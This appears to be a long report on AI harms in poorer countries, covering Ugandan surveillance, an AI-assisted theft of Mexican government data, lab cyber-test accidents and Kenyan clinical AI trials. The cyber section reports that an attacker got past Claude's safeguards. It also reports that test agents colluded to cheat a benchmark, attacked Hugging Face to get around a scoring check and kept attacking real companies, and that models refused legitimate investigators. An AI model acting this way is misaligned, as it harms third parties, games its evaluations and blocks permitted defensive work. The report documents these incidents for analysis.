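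Rights groups draw the opposite conclusion, that weak courts make even a poor system dangerous. The hypothetical live search described earlier, with its 1,000 false alerts a day, is consistent with both views. If officers ignore the alerts, the system does nothing. If they arrest ten of the 1,000 people and a judge frees each of them the next day, those people lose ten days of liberty in total. But in April 2025, Ugandan police arrested 11 people who were trying to deliver a protest letter about an oil pipeline to a bank, and the authorities held them for 90 days before releasing them to await trial, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Uganda* (2026). If the ten wrongly arrested people were held that long, they would lose 900 days in total.

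More accurate software would spare many of those ten people, but it would also help a government find its opponents, including protesters whom the police want to identify.

Weak courts are only part of the problem in Uganda, because even a strong ruling may not last. In January 2025 the Supreme Court banned military trials of civilians, and in June President Museveni signed a law that allowed them again. A year later the army was seizing government critics and holding them incommunicado before handing them over for what Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2026) calls bogus prosecutions.

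However, the same weakness makes AI less necessary. Security forces that can take people away in unmarked vans, or arrest more than 2,300 suspects in two weeks as they did in Kampala in June 2026, do not need a face match first. AI therefore probably contributes only modestly to repression in Uganda. It is likely to contribute most when police want particular people they failed to catch at a protest, and Wakabi says that Ugandan authorities do use it to identify protesters after protests have ended.

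Cameras may also keep people away from protests without identifying anyone. Wakabi says that activists and journalists in the countries his team studied are less willing to attend protests because they fear later arrest. Even a broken camera can have this effect if people don't know it is broken. Researchers know about this fear mostly from what people tell them. These accounts are good evidence that the fear exists, but they don't show how many people stayed home because of cameras rather than because police had shot protesters before.

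### Uganda's vehicle trackers

The Ugandan system that could reveal the most about people's movements tracks vehicles and doesn't use facial recognition. In 2021 the government agreed a $257 million deal for digital number plates with a Russian company, Joint Stock Company Global Security, at about twice the price of the Huawei cameras. Motorists pay between $13 and $190 each for the new plates. Each vehicle also gets a device with a SIM card that lets the police follow it in real time, even on roads without cameras.

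Police say the trackers work. In one murder case, they followed a car linked to the killing, arrested two suspects and recovered the vehicle, according to The Observer. Kimathi reports that Otafiire told the committee the system was "useless" when he was internal affairs minister.

Nobody has published rules on who may search the location records or how long the state keeps them. *Uganda is tracking its vehicles* (Ludger, 2026), an opinion article from the digital-rights group Thraets, notes that Uganda has a data protection law and an office to enforce it. Thraets found no sign in the parliamentary hearings that anyone had consulted the office before the system went live. The law also allows the state to collect personal data for national security, which a government that treats its opponents as a threat could use to justify tracking them.

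Parliament has provided some oversight. In 2023 the deputy speaker sent an inquiry into the deal to a classified committee whose report only a few officials would see. The 2026 inquiry has heard ministers in public, and its chair has asked how the company got access to the police command centre. The works ministry is linking the vehicle register to owners' phone numbers and email addresses so that officers can contact them if someone tampers with a plate. Anyone who broke into the combined records could learn where a driver lives, worships and attends meetings, and how to contact them.

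## Cyberattacks with AI: a breach in Mexico and accidents at leading laboratories

Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone broke into the computer systems of Mexican government agencies and copied tax, vehicle and property records. Commercial AI systems did much of the technical work. The records that Uganda is now combining would be a similar target. During 2026, American AI laboratories also found that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into real organisations' computers during tests.

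The theft was misuse, and its victims were in Mexico, a middle-income country that had no part in building the AI. The break-ins during tests were accidents that began at the laboratories.

### The theft of Mexican government data

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, made the breach public in late February 2026. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes roughly a month of activity that started in December. According to Gambit's technical report of 10 April, summarised in Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, the campaign lasted until mid-February and affected nine agencies, including the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility.

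The stolen data came to about 150 gigabytes and included 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the records cannot all belong to different living Mexicans. Valverde (2026), in *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*, describes them as covering individuals and entities, and some are probably duplicates or belong to people who have died. Unless the thief compressed the records, they averaged at most about 770 characters each, which is about the size of a register entry and much too short for a full tax return.

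Gambit found the attacker's conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, among evidence left publicly accessible online. The attacker wrote more than 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,000 commands on government computers. Gambit attributes about 75% of the remote activity to Claude. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 helped sort the stolen material, producing 2,597 reports on 305 servers. Claude refused some requests throughout the campaign, but the attacker got past its initial safeguards in about 40 minutes.

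Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts and confirmed that the user had kept probing until the safeguards failed. OpenAI also banned accounts but said its tools had refused the attempts it identified, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports. OpenAI's models may have refused requests that looked like hacking while accepting harmless-looking requests to summarise documents.

The Mexican authorities confirmed much less. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied a breach. The tax authority did not immediately comment. Valverde reports that the anticorruption ministry opened several investigations, partly to find out whether outsiders had broken in or insiders had misused their passwords.

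Gambit had an interest in the story, because it published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. However, *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, gives those findings some independent support. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the attack on the water utility. Gambit supplied the files, so Dragos could check what the attacker's tools did but not how Gambit had obtained the files.

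The water utility was the only target where the attack might have caused physical harm. After the operator had entered the utility's office network, Claude identified a server linked to the equipment that runs the water system and suggested it as a valuable target. The operator had shown no earlier interest in such equipment. Claude's attempts to log in failed, and Dragos found no sign that anyone had reached the water controls.

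### How much of the Mexican theft was due to AI

Claude accounted for 75% of the activity, but that share does not measure how much AI added to the harm. If every command had taken a person the same effort, a lone hacker without AI would have needed four times as long, or ten months instead of two and a half. In two and a half months, that hacker might have reached two agencies instead of nine. The time saved could have been larger, because Dragos found that Claude cut tool-building from days or weeks to hours. Dragos also found that the techniques were well known.

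Mexican agencies were losing data in leaks with no known use of AI. In September 2025 a leak affected nearly 20 million pensioners, and the social security institute blamed an insider. After a separate leak in January 2026, the government's digital agency acknowledged that intruders had used valid passwords, according to TV Azteca. Some of the systems involved were more than 20 years old, and private contractors ran some of them and maintained them poorly.

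Weak protection made the Mexican theft possible, and AI probably made it broader and faster. The harm to ordinary Mexicans is still unclear. Gambit did not know what, if anything, the operator had done with the government employees' identities, and fraudsters can use a stolen tax number for years.

Similar cases are appearing in other countries outside the richest group. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) describes thefts from four Ukrainian organisations. In October 2026 the security firm Straiker reported that a group with apparent links to Mexico had used several AI models, including Claude, Grok and Kimi, against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America, according to El Punto Crítico's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026). The number of successful break-ins may be far smaller.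 The models came from different companies, including the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, so a ban by one company would not have stopped the group.

### The tests that reached real computers

Laboratories test whether their models can hack partly because their safety frameworks require it. In a typical test, an agent has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The laboratory switches off some of the safeguards that customers would encounter to measure what the model can do without them. The practice computers are supposed to be cut off from the internet.

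In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of such tasks called ExploitGym. Design mistakes made some of the tasks impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, discovered a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

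The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flags. Their logged reasoning shows that they expected the scoring software to read their records and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they attacked a real company to find out how the software worked and get around the check. METR believes OpenAI had never switched that check on.

METR's evidence is unusually detailed but incomplete. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that AI agents had to do much of the reading. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published account, but METR said this had not affected its important conclusions, except where noted.

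The other well-documented accidents involved Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models entered three organisations' systems from tests built by an outside partner. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. A fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light in August.

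In the case that worried Anthropic most, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. The software was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords taken from that system to get into the company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but continued the attack.

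In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In September it concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence selectively, favouring the conclusion that they were in a simulation, and had recklessly kept pursuing their tasks. When its researchers recreated a similar test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30%. The company cautioned that behaviour in a simulation may not predict behaviour on the real internet.

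Other laboratories have had similar accidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute also disclosed that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

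### Why the known accidents began at laboratories

The simplest explanation for the accidents is that laboratories instruct their strongest models to attack, remove safeguards and let them work for many hours, which hardly anyone else does. Anthropic thinks such accidents are unlikely in ordinary use, and the safeguards it ships to customers would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. A ministry in Malawi that uses a chatbot to draft letters does not run the same risk.

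The task also influenced whom the agents attacked. Agents looking for information about an AI test attacked Hugging Face because it looked useful, and another victim had the same name as a fictional company. Agents are more likely to come across organisations connected to AI research than a rural clinic.

Detection explains a good deal of the rest. The table shows who noticed each break-in:

| Break-in | Who ran the AI | Who was hurt | How it came to light |
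|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | An unknown operator | Government agencies | A security firm found the operator's records |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Hugging Face | The victim's own monitoring |
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic and its test partner | An unnamed company | Anthropic's review of transcripts |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic and its test partner | A security company and other systems | Anthropic's review of transcripts |

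Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it uses AI to sort security alerts. It published an account on 16 July, when it still did not know who had attacked it. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems three days later. It announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The victims of Anthropic's models did worse. When the company disclosed the first three incidents, it had been able to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The models had broken in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. An organisation that leaves such weaknesses open probably doesn't read its logs either, whatever country it is in.

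Anthropic found the incidents only because it had kept complete records and searched all the relevant ones. Six of the 141,006 test runs in its first review had led to a break-in, and a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. For its second review, the company searched 481 million transcripts. A small software firm that runs an open-weight model as an agent may keep no transcripts, and the victims of its accidents would see only an unexplained intrusion, if they noticed anything.

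Yet a laboratory searching its own records is as likely to find a victim in a poor country as in a rich one. If Claude had entered a hospital's server in Malawi during one of these tests, Anthropic's transcripts would have shown it as clearly as a break-in in California. This makes laboratory records a better guide to where test accidents do harm than press reports, which favour English-speaking countries. However, Anthropic did not name the three organisations or their countries in its July disclosure. One of its models scanned about 9,000 targets, which could have been in any country. So although the known accidents cluster by where the models were built and run, much less is known about where they did harm.

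Poor detection is also a weaker explanation for the absence of very destructive accidents. A copied database can go unnoticed for years, but people notice when a port stops clearing cargo or a hospital loses its records, even if they never learn that an AI agent caused it.

### Costa Rica's emergency and Africa's ransomware

The 2022 attacks on Costa Rica show how much damage hackers can do without AI. In April the Russian-speaking gang Conti attacked the finance ministry with ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. The ministry shut down the systems it used to collect taxes and clear goods through customs. Conti asked for $10 million, then doubled its demand, and the government refused to pay. President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he took office. At the end of the month another gang, Hive, attacked the fund that runs the public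 hospitals, and staff went back to using paper records.

A widely repeated estimate put business losses at about $30 million a day, which would have been almost a sixth of Costa Rica's output of roughly $190 million a day that year. Much of the trade was probably delayed rather than lost, but the attack still disrupted taxes, imports and medical appointments in a country of about five million people. The gangs did not need AI that would be considered advanced by today's standards.

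Poor infrastructure can both prevent harm and worsen it, so the country most at risk may be one that has put its services online without backups or trained responders.

INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), which combines a survey of police in 36 countries with data from security companies, provides the best support for the claim that fewer computers mean fewer attacks. South Africa, the continent's most digitised large economy, had 92% of the ransomware detections that the company TrendAI recorded in 2025. It also had 43.6% of the known, exploitable weaknesses that the Shadowserver Foundation found in Africa, compared with 9.1% for Nigeria. Nigeria has about twice as many internet users, so South Africa had roughly ten times as many weaknesses per user. The most likely reason is that South Africa has far more servers and office networks, which people don't need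 to use the internet on a phone.

But the number of detections depends on where security software is installed as well as where attacks happen. Cabo Verde, with about half a million people, had 16,997 ransomware detections, or around 32 for every 1,000 residents, compared with about six in South Africa. A few badly infected networks or a few large TrendAI customers could produce this result. Either way, the 92% does not mean that the average South African is the most at risk. INTERPOL also reports that 89% of responding countries called under-reporting a pervasive problem, and only a handful of African countries require victims to disclose attacks within a fixed time.

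The same caution applies to INTERPOL's best-known figure on AI. In August, INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI was enabling 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa. Its assessment also describes police units that lack the tools to deal with AI-generated content, and such units cannot reliably count the crimes that used AI. "Enabling" could also cover anything from a fully automated attack to a better-written email.

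Backups explain the size of the damage better than they explain the number of attacks. In August 2025 a suspected ransomware attack hit the monitoring systems of Uganda's electricity transmission company, which used its backup procedures to restore service. That same month ransomware stopped Nigeria's customs service from clearing cargo at major ports, which cost an estimated $18 million in storage fees. Both countries had digitised an essential service, and INTERPOL's account doesn't suggest that Uganda's attackers were less skilled. However, a monitoring system may also be easier to do without than a customs system.

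Partial digitisation is worst when a country's ability to recover from attacks has not kept up with it, as some invented figures show. Suppose that a mostly paper-based country has put 10% of its services on computers and needs 60 days to recover from an attack on all of them. It loses the equivalent of six days of all its services. A half-modernised country with 60% of its services on computers and a recovery time of 30 days loses 18 days. A rich country with 95% and a recovery time of three days loses about three days. If the half-modernised country could recover in five days, it would also lose only three days, without giving up any of its computers.

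Partial digitisation has one advantage. Costa Rica's hospitals could return to paper because staff still knew how to use it, whereas a hospital that threw out its forms ten years ago might have to close wards. Backups and paper don't help against theft, because even if Mexico restored every file, the attacker would still have its citizens' records.

### From the patch to its installation

A patch is a correction to software. It protects nobody until the people who run the software install it, and its release helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. The danger lasts from when someone can write a working attack until the last user installs the patch.

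Researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, The Next Web reported in "PHP rushes out emergency patches". PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October 2026. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before website owners installed the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's "PHP2Shell postmortem" (December 2026).

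By 26 October, nobody had reported the feared mass exploitation, though SC Media UK reported that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers. Only five days had passed, and a thief who wanted to keep access to a website would have no reason to announce it.

Faster attacks do not necessarily hurt slow countries most. Suppose that every day the owners of a fixed share of the remaining vulnerable websites install the patch. In country A, half of the sites are safe after three days, and in country B after 30. The table gives the share still vulnerable when attackers are ready (the figures are again invented):

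| Attackers ready after | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 1% | 63% |
| 5 days | 31% | 89% |

If AI shortens the attackers' work from 20 days to five, country A's exposure rises about thirtyfold, while country B's rises by less than half. Country B is still in much more danger, but most of that danger comes from the 30 days and existed before AI. AI would add to the danger there mainly by making small targets worth attacking.

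Real figures on patching speed are scarce for poor countries. Shadowserver's African data show how many weaknesses there are, but not how long they stay open. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found a median of 32 days to fix serious flaws in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls, and that organisations fully fixed only about 54% of them during the year. These worldwide figures suggest that country B's 30 days would be fairly ordinary.

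A server is also not always in the same country as the people who depend on it. A shop in Accra may rent its website from a hosting company in Germany, which can patch thousands of sites in an afternoon. Many ministries, however, keep their own ageing servers because they don't want citizens' records held abroad, and they have to patch those servers themselves.

Data on cybersecurity institutions are better than data on the people who staff them. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, found in its *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* that 139 of the 194 countries it assessed had an active national computer response team, leaving 55 without one. INTERPOL describes many African police units as short of staff and certified investigators, but its description is not a headcount. A national team also cannot patch a hospital's server if nobody at the hospital is available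 to work with it.

### Who gets the strongest tools for defence

Models that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The outside partners it named at launch were all based in the United States, so none came from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and the only bank was JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

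For products used worldwide, giving a few large companies early access is probably the fastest way to protect poor countries too. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a bank in Lusaka gets the fix by installing a free update. The PHP fixes protect websites everywhere in the same way. Giving the model to a thousand small banks first would have spread a dangerous tool widely and fixed less software.

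This reasoning fails for software that only one country uses. Microsoft will not examine the 20-year-old systems that contractors run for Mexican agencies, and no vendor will send a patch for them. The people responsible for those systems would need to use the model themselves or have somebody they trust use it for them. Poorer governments also have a lot of this software, because old systems cost money to replace.

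Commercial AI models can refuse to help defenders investigate an attack, even when the defenders can pay for them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained the attackers' commands, because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days.

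Hugging Face is an AI company with suitable computers and people who know how to run such a model. A provincial tax office has neither, and renting computers nearby is harder in sub-Saharan Africa, which has a small share of the world's data-centre capacity. The operator in Mexico got past Claude's safeguards in 40 minutes. Safeguards that block honest investigators for longer than they block a thief hurt the victim more than they help, though they may still deter many less persistent people.

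Laboratories could narrow this gap by verifying national response teams in advance, so that investigators in San José or Kampala would already have access when an attack begins. But a stronger model would have made little difference in several of these cases. Old passwords that still worked helped the intruders in Mexico's January leak. INTERPOL attributes the theft of 500,000 records from Namibia's national telecoms company to unpatched flaws in one passage and to an administrator's page left open to the internet in another. Cancelling the passwords and closing the page would have taken only a few hours.

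## Clinical AI in Nairobi and medical translation in Tigrinya

AI can hurt a patient in a clinic even when everyone involved is trying to help her. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors for every 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 3.9, according to Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. A wrong answer from software could do more damage where so few people can catch it. The software could also do the most good there, because health workers often have nobody else to ask.

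Two studies in Nairobi mostly support the hopeful view. An AI assistant reduced health workers' mistakes, and neither study found that its advice had injured anyone or that patients recovered better. The evidence on machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, is more worrying, but it consists of dangerous translations, and nobody followed patients to see whether these hurt them.

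### A second opinion for clinical officers

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers see most patients. These officers study for three years and then spend a year under supervision. In January 2025 Penda gave half of them a tool called AI Consult, which checks their work during patient visits.

Each time an officer finishes a key part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the tool sends her notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. Penda's instructions to the model include a summary of clinical guidelines and a description of what its clinics can do. The tool shows the answer as a colour, on average in under three seconds. Green means no concern, and yellow means there is advice that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge, but she can then carry on without changing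 anything.

Michigan Public (2026) describes how this worked for an officer named Njeri, who heard a whoosh when she listened to an infant's heart. She said she would have missed it on any other day, and credited the tool. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started the child on medicines. One success story can't show how often the tool helps, and this one also depended on Njeri using her stethoscope and having a specialist to whom she could send the child.

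### What the 2025 study found

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 57 officers to have the AI tool and 49 to work without it. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from 5,666 visits and marked clinically meaningful errors. The doctors did not know that the study concerned AI.

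The table covers the main period, from March onwards. The error rates are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

| Visits with an error in | Without the tool | With the tool | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

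The tool prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14 and a diagnostic error in about one in 18. At that rate, about 29,000 fewer of Penda's 400,000 visits a year would involve a treatment error.

One reason to be careful with these figures is that OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and selected the doctors who judged the notes. Two doctors who read the same notes agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than chance. The doctors didn't know which officers had the tool, so their disagreement probably did more to hide a difference between the groups than to create one. A more serious problem is that the doctors judged only the notes and never saw a patient. If the tool prompts an officer to write more down, she will look like a better clinician even if she treats people in the same way, and the largest improvement was in recording the patient's history.

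Training seems to have mattered a great deal. In the first month, officers had little more than an introduction to the tool, and many ignored its red alerts. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors (6% and 4%) were too small to distinguish from chance. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to coach the others, and showed officers how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. It also persuaded officers who wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy to write them during the visit. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool, but stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the software recorded alerts without displaying them.

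Engineers also fixed a serious delay in the software during that first month, so the study can't separate the effect of coaching from that of faster answers. Either way, a ministry that bought the same model and installed it without the coaching and the software fix should expect results closer to the first month's.

Penda had already achieved much without a language model. In 2019 and 2020 it introduced simple decision trees that reminded officers of the guidelines for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to those guidelines rose from the national level of 40% to over 90%, though other quality work was going on at the same time. In 2025, AI added to these gains in the wide range of cases that the decision trees didn't cover.

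The doctors found a treatment error in a third of visits where the tool's final rating of the treatment was green, and in 68% of visits where it was red. The colours were therefore informative, but an officer who took green to mean "correct" would often have been wrong.

Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visits. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer.

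### The randomised trial

A trial whose main measure was patients' health began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) announced the results on 26 June. Agweyu and colleagues, whose team included Penda staff, randomly assigned 103 officers in 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

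Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, but the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. One busy clinic supplied 1,088 of the AI group's patients and 401 of the control group's. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the estimated effect of AI was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, which includes no effect.

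The result is compatible with a real reduction in errors. In the first study, about 570 of every 1,000 visits without the tool had a treatment error, but in the trial only about 20 of every 1,000 patients had a treatment failure. Even if errors caused all of those failures, only about one error in 28 led to a failure within two weeks. The tool prevented about 72 errors per 1,000 visits, so if those were typical errors, it would prevent two or three failures. A trial would need roughly 90,000 patients, about nine times as many as this one enrolled, to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small.

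Other features of the trial may also have hidden a benefit. Some officers in the control group had probably used the tool until a few days before the trial. The first study suggests they would have kept some of what they learned, because officers with the tool made fewer mistakes over time even before any alert appeared. Penda offered no extra incentives to use the tool during the trial. The researchers note that Penda's care was already good, which left less to improve.

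The officers with AI wrote better notes, and reviewers were more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. Spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient, and running the model cost four cents. But the tool did not change how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly for fever, or how often they diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition.

The UN panel's report, published days after the trial, states that clinical AI in Kenya "demonstrated improved outcomes". That is fair if "outcomes" means the quality of notes and decisions, but wrong if it means patients' health, as many readers will assume. Bilal Mateen, a member of the panel, also co-authored the trial.

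### Bad advice and ignored advice

Agweyu and colleagues asked experts to review 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. The experts rated 42 of them unsafe or somewhat unsafe and 918 safe. None of the 27 hospital admissions and six deaths during the trial appeared to result from the tool, but the trial was far too small to rule out rare harms.

The officers' main fault was disregarding good advice. They fully followed the AI's advice in only 195 of the 1,000 cases. The experts judged the officer's response to the alert unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those included every alert the experts had not rated safe, officers mishandled safe advice in at least 634. People often propose keeping a human in charge as the remedy for AI's mistakes. At Penda, this probably stopped some bad advice, but officers certainly disregarded a lot of good advice too.

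Doctors can also trust software too much. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave doctors in Pakistan a chatbot's suggestions for written cases. All had taken a course on using AI. Those who received accurate suggestions scored about 85%, while those whose suggestions included planted mistakes scored about 73%. The study did not involve real patients, and the researchers planted far more errors than the Nairobi experts found. Still, the result suggests that even doctors trained to use AI can miss a chatbot's mistakes.

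### Insecticide for antibiotics

The UN panel's best-known examples of medical error by AI involve Tigrinya, a language spoken by seven to nine million people. Machine translation turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes, and it changed "antibiotics" to "insecticides" in a statement to a patient about what she had received through a drip. The panel took these examples from *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025). It placed them in a passage about generative AI, but the study mainly tested Google Translate, which the researchers chose partly because doctors already use it with patients. They also tried NLLB, an open-weight translation model from Meta, and found that it performed poorly.

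The researchers translated 500 English sentences into Tigrinya and 500 into Amharic, Ethiopia's most widely used language. Half of each set came from health information published by the World Health Organization and half from notes that a Boston hospital gave patients going home. Native speakers rated how much harm each translation could do, and a doctor who speaks both languages checked their ratings.

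In both languages, more than 17% of the mistranslations in the hospital notes carried a high clinical risk, and others were life-threatening. One Amharic translation dropped the word "amoxicillin" but kept the dose, so the patient would know how much to take but not which drug. Another translation said to put weight on a limb when the original said not to. A warning to call the doctor above five pounds was translated as five kilograms, more than twice as much.

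These rates do not describe everyday use. To choose the sentences, the researchers translated many into the target language and back into English, then deliberately sampled both those that came back badly garbled and those that came back intact. They also considered how many medical terms each sentence contained. Ordinary instructions would probably have fewer errors per sentence, but they contain many sentences. If only one sentence in 50 had a dangerous error, a ten-sentence note would still have an 18% chance of containing at least one.

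The main cause is a shortage of text. *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025) reports that most studies of Tigrinya translation have used fewer than 20,000 pairs of matching sentences. A system trained on few examples of "mass" meaning a lump will translate it as a collection of things. Nigatu and colleagues tried rewording the English before translating it, and translating through a related language, but both methods left some errors and added new ones. Consistent errors may be easier to fix. Google Translate repeatedly translated "antibiotic" as "insecticide", so Google could remove many dangerous errors by correcting that one word.

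### Whether newer models still make these mistakes

Newer language models translate health texts better than older systems, but not reliably. *OpenWHO* (Merx, Suominen and colleagues, 2025) tested systems on World Health Organization material in low-resource languages and found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the older NLLB. In *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), a Gemini model translated a phrase in Dinka, a language spoken mainly in South Sudan, as a question about a name given "in the sugar". The phrase meant "with your history of diabetes". The translation was from Dinka into English, so in a clinic the doctor would misunderstand the patient.

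Neither result shows how well the best models of late 2026 translate Tigrinya. Given how much models have improved in general, they probably don't mistranslate "antibiotics" as "insecticide" as regularly as Google Translate did. But the UN panel reports that the gap between dominant and under-represented languages has not been narrowing, which is a reason to test the models before assuming they have improved in Tigrinya.

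Researchers usually compare a model's medical knowledge across languages with exam questions. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) puts the same kinds of questions to models in several languages, including Zulu, and found that they did worse in low-resource ones. Even these scores may overstate the models' ability in those languages. One Zulu question asks the model to choose between "I-Ampicillin", "I-Ceftriaxone", "I-Doxycycline" and "I-Nitrofurantoin", which are the English drug names with a Zulu prefix. The translation instructions require medical terms to stay in English unless the other language has a well-established name for them. A model can therefore rely on English words that a woman in Durban describing her symptoms in Zulu won't use. Translation faults could instead lower the scores by making questions harder than the originals.

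### How an error becomes an injury

A mistake is more likely to hurt someone where fewer people can catch it. Suppose a Tigrinya speaker in Boston reads a mistranslation that says her pills are insecticide. She will probably ask about it, the hospital can phone an interpreter, and a pharmacist has labelled the bottle. If she is a refugee in eastern Sudan, where the doctor speaks Arabic and the clinic has no interpreter, she may stop taking the pills without telling anyone. When the infection returns, the doctor may conclude that the drug has failed.

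The danger from medical translation errors extends to rich countries. A nurse in Tigray normally speaks Tigrinya, so patients and health workers most need machine translation where Tigrinya speakers are foreigners. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Low-Resource Multilingual Machine Translation in the Medical Domain*, a 2026 thesis from the University of Geneva, is part of a project to help health workers in Geneva talk to patients in languages including Tigrinya, and also tests translation into pictures. In Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, the risk is greater when people use a phone to translate English health advice, because no health worker is present to notice a mistake.

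Patients who consult a chatbot alone have even less protection. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses a randomised study by Andrew Bean and colleagues in which members of the British public used chatbots to assess written medical scenarios. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, partly because they left out important details, and did no better than people without chatbots. The volunteers were writing in their own language, English, which most models would handle best. Ranji, who studies diagnosis at the University of California, San Francisco, advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis for now.

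A correct answer can also fail to help a patient who gets no follow-up care. In the Nairobi trial, officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 285 patients and started treatment for only 59 of them, with no clear difference between the groups. About one in 20 of the patients they classified as at risk of diabetes had a test. Software that finds more disease does little good when so few patients are then treated. The eye screening in India, by contrast, had a care network ready to treat the people it identified.

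Finally, someone has to notice the injury. Since 2020, any member of Penda's staff has been able to report a safety concern, and the clinical quality team reviews every report. The company also phones patients and can see the model's answers beside the officer's notes. Most small clinics have none of this, so errors there go unnoticed, like the harms that incident databases miss. Segun and colleagues propose an African early-warning system for AI, but it would still depend on clinics recording what went wrong.

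### The care people would otherwise get

Doctors found a treatment error in half of visits with AI Consult and 57% of visits without it. Withdrawing the tool because of the first figure would have added about 72 visits with a treatment error for every 1,000 patients. This is a net figure, so it already counts any errors caused by the tool's bad advice.

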